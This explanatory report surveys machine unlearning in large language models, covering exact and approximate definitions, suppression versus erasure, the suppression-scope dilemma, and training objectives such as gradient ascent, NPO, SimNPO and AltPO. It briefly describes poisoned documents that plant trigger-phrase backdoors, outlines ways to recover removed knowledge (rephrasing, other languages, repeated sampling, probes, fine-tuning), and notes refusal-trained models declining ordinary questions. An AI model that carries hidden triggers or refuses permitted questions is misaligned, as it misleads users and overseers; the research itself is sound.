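# Machine unlearning in large language models, and why some learned features resist erasure

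## What unlearning means and how a language model stores what it learned

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen data, knowledge or abilities from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. This report covers large language models, neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Privacy is the oldest motive for unlearning. Models can memorise personal data, and Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have such data erased. Copyright is another motive, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites the New York Times suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as information that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons.

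### The forget set and the retrained reference

Suppose a training collection contains, among billions of other documents, a short biography of an invented novelist, Lena Marwick, which gives her birthplace as Bergen. Someone asks the developer to remove it. The biography is then the *forget set*, and everything else in the collection is the *retain set*. The ideal result, called the *retrained reference*, is the model the developer would have got by training from the start on the retain set alone.

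Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the retain set, which is the rest of D. A training algorithm A turns data into a model, so the original model is A(D) and the retrained reference is A(R). An unlearning procedure U takes the original model and the forget set and returns a new model, U(A(D), F). Unlearning is *exact* if U(A(D), F) and A(R) have the same probability distribution. Training starts from random parameter values and uses the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. The definition therefore compares distributions, because comparing the parameters of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model can't show whether unlearning was exact.

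*Approximate* unlearning asks only that the two distributions lie within some tolerance of each other. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, stress that one may measure the distance on the models' parameters or on their behaviour, so long as the point of comparison remains retraining without F. A common version borrows its form from differential privacy, a way of bounding how much any one record can affect a result. For every set S of possible models it requires

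Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. Setting ε and δ to zero gives back exact unlearning.

A model can meet these definitions and still answer correctly on examples from the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the retrained reference may get some of the forgotten examples right because it can generalise from the remaining data. If a newspaper interview in the retain set also mentions that Marwick comes from Bergen, the retrained reference will learn it from there, and a correctly unlearned model should retain it too. Often, though, the person making the request wants the fact itself removed, wherever the model learned it, and nobody can list every document that contributed. Work on language models therefore uses "forget set" for facts and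 whole topics as well as for documents, although researchers dispute whether removing facts or topics should count as unlearning.

### From subtraction to approximation

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term and proposed a way to avoid retraining. The method rewrites learning algorithms so that the model depends on its training data only through a small number of sums. To unlearn a sample, the system subtracts that sample's term from each sum and recomputes the model. Similarly, if you keep the total and the count behind an average, you can remove one entry without adding up the rest again. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining without a polluted sample took over a day, while the subtraction took less than a second.

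A neural network has no such term to subtract. Training is a long series of small updates, each starting from the model that the earlier ones produced. Marwick's biography shifts the model slightly at one step, and every later step builds on that shift. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019, published in final form in 2021) dealt with this by limiting in advance how far any document's influence could spread. Its scheme, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), splits the data into shards and trains one model on each, and the models vote on the answer. Within each shard, the system adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. To delete a record, the system needs to retrain only the model for the affected shard, starting from the last copy saved before that record was added.

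This gives exact unlearning, but it loses more accuracy on harder tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the speed-up fell to 1.36 times and accuracy dropped by 19.45 points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from a network already trained on other images reduced the drop to about two points.

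Even this is mostly impractical for a large language model. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge full or partial retraining prohibitively expensive at billions or trillions of parameters, and sharding doesn't help if the model was already trained without it. Outside auditors also usually cannot get the training data, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Success is thus still defined by comparison with a retrained model, which almost nobody can produce. In practice, most researchers pursue the looser goal of making the model lose the content of the forget set and keep everything else. How well it still performs on everything else is its *utility*.

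### How a fact passes through the network

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens "Lena Marwick was born in", it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The numbers that determine this computation are the model's *weights*, and a large model has billions of them. During training, the algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that follows in the text and computes a penalty, or *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the next token is "Bergen" and the model gave it a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 90% it is about 0.1. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more text.

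*Pretraining* is the long first training run over a huge collection of text. *Fine-tuning* trains the same model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. It may adjust all the weights, or freeze them and train only small added matrices, as in the widely used method LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Most unlearning methods for language models are a kind of fine-tuning with an unusual objective.

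Between the incoming tokens and the prediction lies a stack of *layers*. At each token position the network keeps a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that every layer updates. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer works by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

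The attention part moves information between positions, for example from the name "Marwick" to the later word "in". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, the MLPs often retrieve facts. After the last layer, the *output layer* converts the final hidden state into a score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

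The model stores Marwick's birthplace permanently in its weights, though no single weight represents "Bergen", and also holds it briefly in its hidden states whenever it processes a text that mentions her name. The answer is only the last step of this process, and it can be changed while most of the earlier steps stay the same.

### Features, superposition and linear probes

To check whether a fact is still inside a model, researchers need a way to identify it in the hidden states. Single neurons, the individual numbers in a layer, are a poor guide because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Much research instead uses *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that carry a piece of information. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction. The hidden state h can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the feature as an arrow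 v of length one in that space. The product v · h measures how far the point lies along the arrow, and therefore how strongly the feature is present. Adding more of v to the hidden state should then push the model's output towards the concept the feature represents.

Many concepts are represented roughly as directions, but some are not, and Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation. Finding one direction for a fact also does not show that the model represents the fact only there.

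A model seems to need far more features than its hidden states have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks fit in more features by using directions that aren't all at right angles. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, measuring along one of them gives 1.31, because the measurement also picks up 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) from the other. Such interference does little harm when few features are active at once. This suits language because any one passage touches on only a small fraction of all possible subjects.

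Because features overlap, removing one also weakens others. If we delete everything that lies along one arrow of the pentagon, the two neighbouring features measure about 0.90 instead of 1, and the two beyond them only about 0.35. In a space of thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller, but they cannot all be zero if there are more features than dimensions. Small networks built to study superposition do show it, but in large language models it remains a widely held hypothesis.

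The standard tool for finding a fact in the hidden states is the *linear probe*. The experimenter freezes the model, runs many texts through it, records the hidden states at some position, and trains a simple classifier to predict the fact from them. For birthplaces, the classifier scores each candidate city by a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and picks the city with the highest score. Experimenters keep the classifier this simple so that a successful prediction reflects what is in the hidden states more than what the classifier has learned to compute.

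Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used nearly linear probes of this kind on a case very close to Marwick's. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts including a birth city, and trained small language models on them from scratch. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. When each person had a single biography with sentences in a fixed order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five differently worded and reordered biographies per person, it answered 96.6% correctly.

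To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li applied the probes just after the person's name, before the text had given any of the six facts. With one biography per person, the probe identified the beginning of the birth city's name 5.9% of the time, against 2.5% for always guessing the most common one. With five varied biographies, it was right essentially every time. The model trained on single biographies had tied the city to the wording that came before it, while the model trained on five had tied it to the person. Because these experiments involved no unlearning, the low score shows that a model can fail a direct question about something that its weights contain.

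In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) rank a successful probe near the bottom of the kinds of evidence about a feature, because it shows that the information can be read but not whether the model uses it. Showing that the model uses it requires altering the feature and seeing the output change. A failed linear probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent. In their example, two rarely active features share a single dimension, and a slightly more complicated readout can recover both almost perfectly, while every linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

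### What can happen to Lena Marwick's birthplace

Suppose that the developer has now applied some unlearning method and asks the model where Lena Marwick was born.

The model may refuse to answer. This withholds "Bergen", but the retrained reference, which was trained without the biography, would respond to Marwick's name as it does to any other unfamiliar name, with "I don't know" or a guess. Refusing only questions about her suggests that the model is withholding something. Its weights may also be nearly unchanged.

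The model may instead answer "Oslo", which looks like success on a test that counts correct answers. Yet a probe on the hidden state after her name may still identify Bergen, a reworded question may draw out the correct answer, or a little fine-tuning on other material may restore it. Experiments have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge in each of these ways. If the fact can still be recovered from the model, both the refusal and the wrong answer are cases of *suppression*.

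The remaining possibility is *erasure*, which means that a stated class of tests can no longer recover the information. The class has to be stated because a fact that questioning and probing fail to reveal may still come back under further training, and no list of tests covers every method someone might try. Erasure does not require the model to give "Bergen" a probability of zero. If the retain set includes reviews that describe Marwick as a Norwegian writer, the retrained reference would rank Bergen among the likelier cities, and an unlearned model should do the same. If it rates Bergen far below every other town in Norway, the unlearning has gone too far, and anyone who compares the probabilities can work out which city the developer wanted removed.

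## Deciding what must be gone, and who might look for it

A developer who promises to remove Lena Marwick from a model could mean that the model will behave as if her biography had never been in the training data, that it will contain no information about her from any source, or only that it will decline to discuss her. A method can achieve one of these and fail at the others, and each has to be checked with a different comparison. The developer therefore first has to decide what to promise, including both what will be gone and who will be unable to recover it.

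### Four targets

The narrowest target is the influence of specified data. The comparison model is the retrained reference, and success means behaving like it, both on questions it gets wrong and on questions it gets right. How much the model has to change depends on how far it relied on the documents in question. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score for this, which Feldman proposed in 2020:

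score(x) = Pr[a model trained on D is right about x] − Pr[a model trained on D without x is right about x]

Suppose models trained with Marwick's biography answer "Bergen" 95% of the time, and models trained without it still do so 93% of the time because several interviews mention the city. The score is 0.02, so unlearning should barely change the model. If the second figure were 5%, the score would be 0.90, and unlearning would have to remove nearly all of the model's success on the question.

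Few developers can afford the retraining that would settle this. Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute if the developer states what it stands in for. If the data entered during fine-tuning, the developer need only repeat the fine-tuning without the data. The developer can also use a smaller model retrained without the data, or the last copy of the model saved before the data was added, although that copy also lacks everything the model learned afterwards.

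A second target is knowledge of a subject, such as Marwick. Unlearning succeeds if the model does no better on questions about her than a model trained without any document that conveys information about her, including documents nobody has listed. The forget set is only a sample of what must be removed, and the method must generalise from it. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which algorithms designed to delete a fully known set failed badly when researchers had found only part of the corruption.

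No dataset determines exactly what belongs to a subject, either, so someone has to decide, and careful people may disagree. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his life, his novels or the films that others made from them.

Abilities are harder to define. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model and later has to remove them. The test compares the unlearned model with one trained without those solutions, and it has to use new problems because a model can refuse to answer the original ones and still keep the skill. If the model trained without the solutions is worse at mathematics than the original, a correctly unlearned model must be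 worse too, which the developer may not want.

Many abilities don't come from any identifiable set of documents. Triantafillou and colleagues give edge detection as an example and exclude such cases from their definition, since there is no obvious set of data to leave out when retraining. For a hazardous ability, the nearest substitute for a retrained model is one pretrained on data from which the developer filtered out the subject. Without such a model, researchers can report how far the score on test questions falls, but they don't know what a model lacking the ability would score.

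The last target is a behaviour, such as explaining how to build a bomb when a user asks. The standard here is a written policy rather than a retrained model, because no set of training documents determines what a model should refuse. The model succeeds if it follows the policy, including on requests unlike those used to train it, and otherwise performs like the original model. If an attacker planted the behaviour through poisoned documents, such as texts that make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, a model retrained without those documents does give a clear standard. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing methods often failed to meet it, even though the forget set consisted entirely of the poisoned samples.

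### Which of these is "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the first target because, they argue, it implies a guarantee that the influence of particular data is gone. Much of the work published under that name instead trains a model to refuse, overwrites its answers or scrambles its internal activity, and then counts how often it fails on questions about the forget set. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, even though a model retrained without that data would answer some of them correctly. This scoring rewards methods that hide answers well, and readers cannot tell which claim a paper is making. Yoon and colleagues would call the other work suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment, depending on its aim.

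Triantafillou and colleagues see the same confusion but propose almost the opposite vocabulary. They define training as reducing a model's errors on a finite set of examples, and learning as generalising beyond them. By analogy, *untraining* reverses the effect of particular examples, while *unlearning* removes the whole concept they illustrate. Under these definitions, what Yoon and colleagues want to call machine unlearning is untraining.

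Untraining one record from a model trained with differential privacy takes no work because the model barely depends on it, but unlearning the record's subject could still require a large change. The privacy guarantee weakens for larger sets of records, with ε growing to kε for k records. Untraining and unlearning also need different tests. A membership inference attack suits untraining because it is used to infer whether a given document was in the training data. A model can pass this test for every document in the forget set and still contain knowledge of the subject from other documents.

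Safety researchers have a good reason for the wider use. A developer who wants to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen cares about what that person can learn from it, whichever documents taught it. If the retain set contains the same knowledge, exact deletion of a listed set leaves the model just as dangerous. Outside researchers often don't know what a model was trained on, and Triantafillou and colleagues note that the forget sets in this work may not have been part of the training data. A retrained model can also be a poor target, because it may invent an answer when it lacks the evidence.

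Yoon and colleagues accept most of this. They reply that a retrained model which invents answers, or which knows a fact from permitted sources, behaves as their definition requires, and that anyone who wants something else is asking for a policy. They would tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided each comes with a stated guarantee and comparison. That seems the most workable outcome, since the broad use is already common. Safety researchers would still have to show that dangerous knowledge is gone, and a low score on a fixed list of questions is weak evidence of that.

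### The suppression-scope dilemma

Many unlearning methods choose a set of answers and lower their probability. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes why this set is hard to choose. If it is too small, the model can reveal the same content in other words, but a large set will include answers that a retrained model would still give.

The cost of blocking too much has a simple lower bound. For one question, let α be the most probability that the method allows the blocked answers in total, and let ρ be the probability that the retrained reference gives them. If α is smaller than ρ, then

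TV(retrained reference, unlearned model) ≥ ρ − α

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of answers. The bound holds because the blocked answers are one such set, and the two models' probabilities for it differ by at least ρ − α.

Suppose the retrained reference was trained on reviews that call Marwick a Norwegian writer. When asked for her birthplace, it gives Bergen a probability of 0.10 and vaguer answers such as "western Norway" another 0.20. If an unlearning method blocks all these answers by capping their combined probability at 0.01, the two models' distributions are at least 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29 apart. Someone who saw one answer from a model chosen by coin toss could then identify the model at least 64.5% of the time by guessing "retrained" if the answer was a blocked one and "unlearned" otherwise.

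Blocking only the word "Bergen" lowers the guaranteed gap to 0.09, but the model can now reply "Norway's second-largest city". Triantafillou and colleagues describe a 2025 finding that this happens in practice, with two common methods for training a model away from specific answers shifting probability to paraphrases of those answers.

Refusal is an extreme case of broad blocking. Requiring a model to say "I don't know" at least 99% of the time limits all other answers to a combined probability of 0.01. If the retrained reference model would say "I don't know" 40% of the time, the gap between the two models is at least 0.59.

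The bound matters only when the goal is to match the retrained reference. A developer who wants certain instructions gone, whatever their source, can accept a large gap from that reference and may even want one. When the reference gives the blocked answers almost no probability, broad blocking creates only a small gap on that question, but nobody knows ρ without retraining.

Cong and colleagues try to avoid choosing a set of answers. They treat the forget set's contribution to an answer as the difference between its log-probability under the original model and under the retrained reference. If the original model gives Bergen a probability of 0.90 and the reference gives it 0.10, the contribution is ln 9, about 2.2, and subtracting it from the original log-probability recovers the reference's 0.10. Since the reference is unavailable, they estimate the contribution with two small assistant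 models. They train one on the forget set and similar retained examples, and the other on those retained examples alone. The system subtracts the first model's scores from the original model's and adds back the second's. On questions that mix forgotten and retained material, this method leaked 22.2% less than an earlier one that also used an assistant model. However, the system applies the correction while answering and leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who obtains those weights can omit the correction.

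### Who might look

How much a removal has to withstand depends on what the person looking for the information can do. An ordinary user can only ask questions, but can choose their wording and language. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) removed facts about invented authors from Llama 3 in English, then tested for them in several languages. By a standard statistical comparison with a model that had never seen the facts, the removal succeeded in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Bilingual reviewers had approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the failure. The result comes from a single unlearning method, but it shows that a removal can pass a test in English and still leave the fact accessible in another language.

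A more persistent user can ask the same question many times. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so a rare answer eventually appears. If the model gives "Bergen" with probability 0.01, that answer has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts and an 83% chance in 176. GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, used repeated prompts in its lawsuit against the music generator Suno. According to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered 176 identical prompts to obtain the disputed output for one song, "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for another, and only four for a third. A user who repeats a question still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy for a song but harder for an unknown person's birthplace.

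Someone who can read a model's hidden states may be able to recover the information that unlearning was meant to remove by using a linear probe, even if the model never outputs it. The developer's staff have this access, and so does everyone else once the weights are public. Filters on questions and answers do not stop them, because they can run the model without the filters.

The strongest of the four can fine-tune the weights, which may bring the knowledge back. Some companies sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep private, so a customer may be able to change a model without being able to inspect it. A fair test has to fine-tune the retrained reference in the same way. If the new training text mentions Bergen, both models will learn it, so only faster relearning by the unlearned model suggests that some of the knowledge remained.

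A removal may be adequate for a chatbot behind a company's interface but useless for a model that anyone can download. Developers of open models face the harder task, because they cannot take back downloaded copies if someone later finds a way to recover the removed knowledge.

Users of a deployed system may also find the fact outside the weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point to search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents, any of which could supply Marwick's biography to a model after it had been removed from the weights. They propose that a removal pass only if the remaining influence stays below a stated limit on every route, under every kind of access and at every time the developer promised to check. If a test is missing, they treat the claim of removal as unsupported.

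### The legal demand

Article 17 of the GDPR requires whoever controls personal data to erase it without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis applies, with exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression. It does not define erasure for a trained network. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court later set the decision aside (Xu et al.). Courts have dealt more directly with memorised text in copyright cases. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of nine song lyrics (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). It held that a reproduction can exist even if nobody locates a separate copy among the parameters and perceiving it takes full access to them. The court ordered OpenAI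 to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model as well as in its answers (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, 2025), so on this reasoning a refusal or an output filter would not be enough. That ruling is under appeal, but the same court made a similar order against Suno in July 2026. A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The judge found that the model does not store or reproduce them (Mondaq, *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*), so the two courts disagreed partly about facts. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

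## Methods that train the model away from the unwanted answers

Most unlearning methods for language models continue training with an objective that makes the answers in the forget set less likely. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, give the form that nearly all these objectives share:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The training algorithm averages the forget loss over questions and answers from the forget set, and the retain loss over examples from the retain set. The *retain weight* λ sets the balance between the two losses. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the model's probability of answer y given question x. For an answer of several tokens, π(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

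Many of the results below come from TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (the forget set). Because the model learned this data during fine-tuning, they can make a reference model by repeating only that stage without the forget set. TOFU's *forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with this reference on the forget set. Values above 0.05 count as success, and a value of 1 means the test found no difference. *Model utility* combines scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

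### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers −log π(y|x). Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

forget loss = log π(y|x)

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimizing log π, the log-probability of the unwanted answer. Because log π has no lower bound, the loss can always fall further, and the gradient grows as the answer becomes less likely. For a one-token answer with probability p, the gradient on that token's score has magnitude 1 − p. Suppose the original model gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.90 and the retrained reference gives it 0.10. The gradient starts at 0.10, is 0.90 when the model matches the reference, and approaches 1 if training continues to lower the probability.

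Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proved for a simple logistic model that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. On TOFU, utility quickly dropped to zero, while forget quality improved briefly and then fell too. They call this catastrophic collapse. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, asked a collapsed model what an invented author's parents did for a living, it kept repeating the word "always". This reply scored perfectly on the usual measures of leakage, which are based on the probability of the true answer and the overlap in wording.

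The objective rewards such replies. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored three replies to one TOFU question by their log-likelihood under the original model. The original model's reply scored −0.007, the retrained reference's reply −0.998, and a collapsed model's string of "keen keen keen" −1.50. A method that minimises likelihood therefore ranks the gibberish above the reply it should imitate. They also found that the retrained reference's log-likelihoods for the true answers vary widely across questions, so no single low target would suit the whole forget set.

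### Gradient difference and the KL penalty

*Gradient difference* adds the ordinary retain loss to gradient ascent:

loss = log π(forget answer) − λ log π(retain answer)

A common alternative replaces the second term with a *KL penalty*. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and here it compares the unlearned model with the original on retain examples. The retain loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token, while the KL penalty discourages changes to the probability of every token, so it also preserves the original model's mistakes.

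Neither addition sets a lower bound on the forget loss, and with enough training the gradient-ascent term can still dominate. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) applied gradient difference to the Books half of the MUSE benchmark, which tests whether a model can unlearn the Harry Potter novels. The unlearned model scored 0.004 on knowledge it should have kept, compared with 0.687 for the retrained reference.

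The protection may also not extend to questions about the forget set. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used gradient difference to remove 10% of the TOFU authors. Utility was 0.64 afterward, slightly above the original model's 0.62. Another language model then judged whether replies about the removed authors were sensible and consistent with the question, and the average score was 0.01 out of 1. The retrained reference scored 1.0, since a model can write a sensible sentence about an author it has never seen.

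### Training towards a replacement answer

Instead of pushing an answer down, a developer can train the model to give another one. The simplest version uses the same reply everywhere:

forget loss = −log π("I don't know" | x)

Training the model to refuse is ordinary training on new data, so its loss can't fall below zero. But the loss doesn't include the true answer, "Bergen". After the question about Marwick's birthplace, "Bergen" becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely. After other words, such as "The novelist Lena Marwick, born in", the loss doesn't directly lower the probability of "Bergen".

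In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested how much this matters. They trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with questions and answers for half of the people. They then made the models unlearn the answers for some of the others and checked whether they could still complete the biographies. After refusal training, the completion score never fell below 98%. Gradient ascent lowered it, but by less than it lowered the score on questions. Krishnan and colleagues point out that the words "I don't know" never appeared in the pretraining data, and that the models very likely just memorised them as a reply. Commercial chatbots are trained on many refusals, so the 98% figure may not apply to them.

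Models trained to refuse can also refuse questions they should answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions. Because the target reply is the same for every question, refusing everything lowers the forget loss just as well as refusing only the questions in the forget set, and only the retain examples discourage such general refusal.

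The "Who's Harry Potter" method, which Eldan and Russinovich published in 2023, used replacements that fit the sentence. As Mekala and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 picked out words particular to the books and proposed generic substitutes. Scores from a copy of the model, trained further on the books, helped to choose the new target words. Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the original model on these targets with the ordinary loss. For Marwick, the target after "was born in" might be "Hamburg", with the surrounding words unchanged. Since the targets are normal text, training on them should not harm the model's fluency, but the method misses passages that reveal the fact without using any of the listed words. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) explain in *Forget What Comes Next* that UNDIAL, a later related method, lowers the scores of the forget-set tokens in the original model's predictions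 and trains the model to match the result.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues kept the downward push of gradient ascent but made it fade. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of tuning chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Their method, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), treats each forget-set answer as a rejected one and drops the preferred half of the pair. Let r be the answer's new probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

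forget loss = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero, which it approaches as r does.

To find the gradient, write u = log r, so that r^β = e^(βu). Differentiating the loss with respect to u gives

(2/β) × βe^(βu) / (1 + e^(βu)) = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The original model's probability is a constant, so u changes exactly as log π(y|x) does. Therefore

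NPO gradient = W × gradient of log π(y|x), with W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Gradient ascent uses only the gradient of log π(y|x). NPO multiplies this gradient by a weight, W, calculated separately for each answer. With β = 0.1, the weights are as follows.

| r (new probability ÷ old) | r^0.1 | W under NPO | Weight under gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 10^−10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1 |

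Because r compares the probabilities of whole answers, moderate drops in the probability of each token can bring it down to 10^−10. A 20-token answer reaches that ratio if each token's probability falls from near 1 to about 0.32. In the logistic model where gradient ascent's drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, NPO's drift grows only logarithmically. As β approaches zero, W approaches 1 for every answer and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

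NPO slows down, but its loss doesn't target the retrained reference. When the probability of "Bergen" has fallen from 0.90 to the reference's 0.10, r is 0.11 and W is still 0.89, so the method keeps lowering the probability past the right value at nearly full strength. The forget loss also doesn't specify what the model should answer instead.

In practice NPO was still a clear improvement. With a retain loss added, it was the only method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison to reach a forget quality above 0.05 when forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors while keeping most of the model's utility. With more weight on the retain loss, it also passed that threshold when forgetting 50% and 90% of the data.

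### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues trace some of NPO's remaining faults to its comparison with the original model. At the start of training, r equals 1 for every answer, so W is also 1, and NPO behaves like gradient ascent while the model's utility is still intact. They measured a larger early drop in utility under NPO than under their own method, SimNPO. W also doesn't reflect how well the model had learned an answer before unlearning. On TOFU, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers but only 0.58 for the shorter half, which Fan and colleagues think are harder to unlearn.

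SimNPO replaces r with q, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, q = π(y|x)^(1/n) for an answer of n tokens. In its usual form the loss is

forget loss = (2/β) log(1 + q^β)

and the weight on the gradient-ascent push becomes (1/n) × 2q^β / (1 + q^β). Take two answers of 20 tokens, one memorised so well that q is 0.99 and one barely known, with q at 0.3. NPO gives both a weight of 1 at the start. SimNPO with β = 2 gives the memorised answer 0.99/20 and the other 0.17/20, so it puts most of its effort where there is most to remove. Dividing by n keeps long answers from dominating the update.

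When Fan and colleagues removed 5% of the TOFU authors, forget quality was 0.99 with SimNPO and 0.79 with NPO, at almost the same utility. *BalDRO* (2026) reports that existing methods still often make a model forget some examples sooner than others. SimNPO, too, drives the probability of the unwanted answer towards zero, regardless of the probability the retrained reference model would give it.

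### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one reply raises the probability of others. Suppose the original model answers "Lena Marwick was born in Bergen" with probability 0.70, "She comes from Bergen" with probability 0.20, and something else with probability 0.10. If training against the first reply lowers its probability to 0.01 and the others grow in proportion, "She comes from Bergen" rises to 0.66. The chance that the model reveals Bergen then falls only from 0.90 to 0.67.

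Real training changes weights that all replies share, so it won't scale the other replies' probabilities so neatly, but Li and colleagues found a similar drift, which they call the squeezing effect. They sampled many replies from a model trained on TOFU, sorted them by probability, and had another language model judge how close each was to the true answer. The most probable replies were the closest in meaning. During unlearning, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made these close replies more probable. Gradient ascent later destroyed them along with everything else, while under NPO they stayed likely. In one example, the true answer was that an invented author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO lowered the probability score for that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still answered that she mainly writes in English.

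Fan and colleagues' results on the news half of MUSE fit this account. NPO cut the model's score for reproducing the articles word for word from 58 to 2.5, far below the retrained reference model's 21. Its score for answering questions about the articles fell only from 63 to 57, compared with 33 for the reference, so the model had kept most of the content after losing the wording.

Li and colleagues respond by adding the model's own confident replies to the forget set. One version samples whole replies and unlearns them too, and another spreads the reduction in probability across the most likely tokens at each position. Sampling whole replies worked better, but its gain over NPO on a combined score for forgetting and utility was often small. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 10% of the authors in the forget set, it scored 0.64 against NPO's 0.63. This remedy also runs into the suppression-scope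 dilemma, because the retrained reference would give some of the same confident replies.

Mekala and colleagues instead specify where the probability should go. Their method, alternate preference optimisation (AltPO), restores the preferred half of the DPO pair. They prompt the model to write plausible false answers to each forget-set question, for example that Marwick was born in Aarhus, and train it to prefer them to the true one. If s is the new probability of the false answer divided by its old probability, the loss is

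forget loss = (2/β) log(1 + (r/s)^β)

NPO is the case where s stays at 1. In AltPO the push fades as the gap between the two answers widens, so making the false answer more likely also weakens the push. With 10% of TOFU as the forget set, the judge gave AltPO's replies about the removed authors 0.86 for being sensible and consistent, against 0.20 for NPO and 0.65 for DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. NPO still had a forget quality of 0.68 and undiminished utility, because neither measure uses the text the model writes about the forget set.

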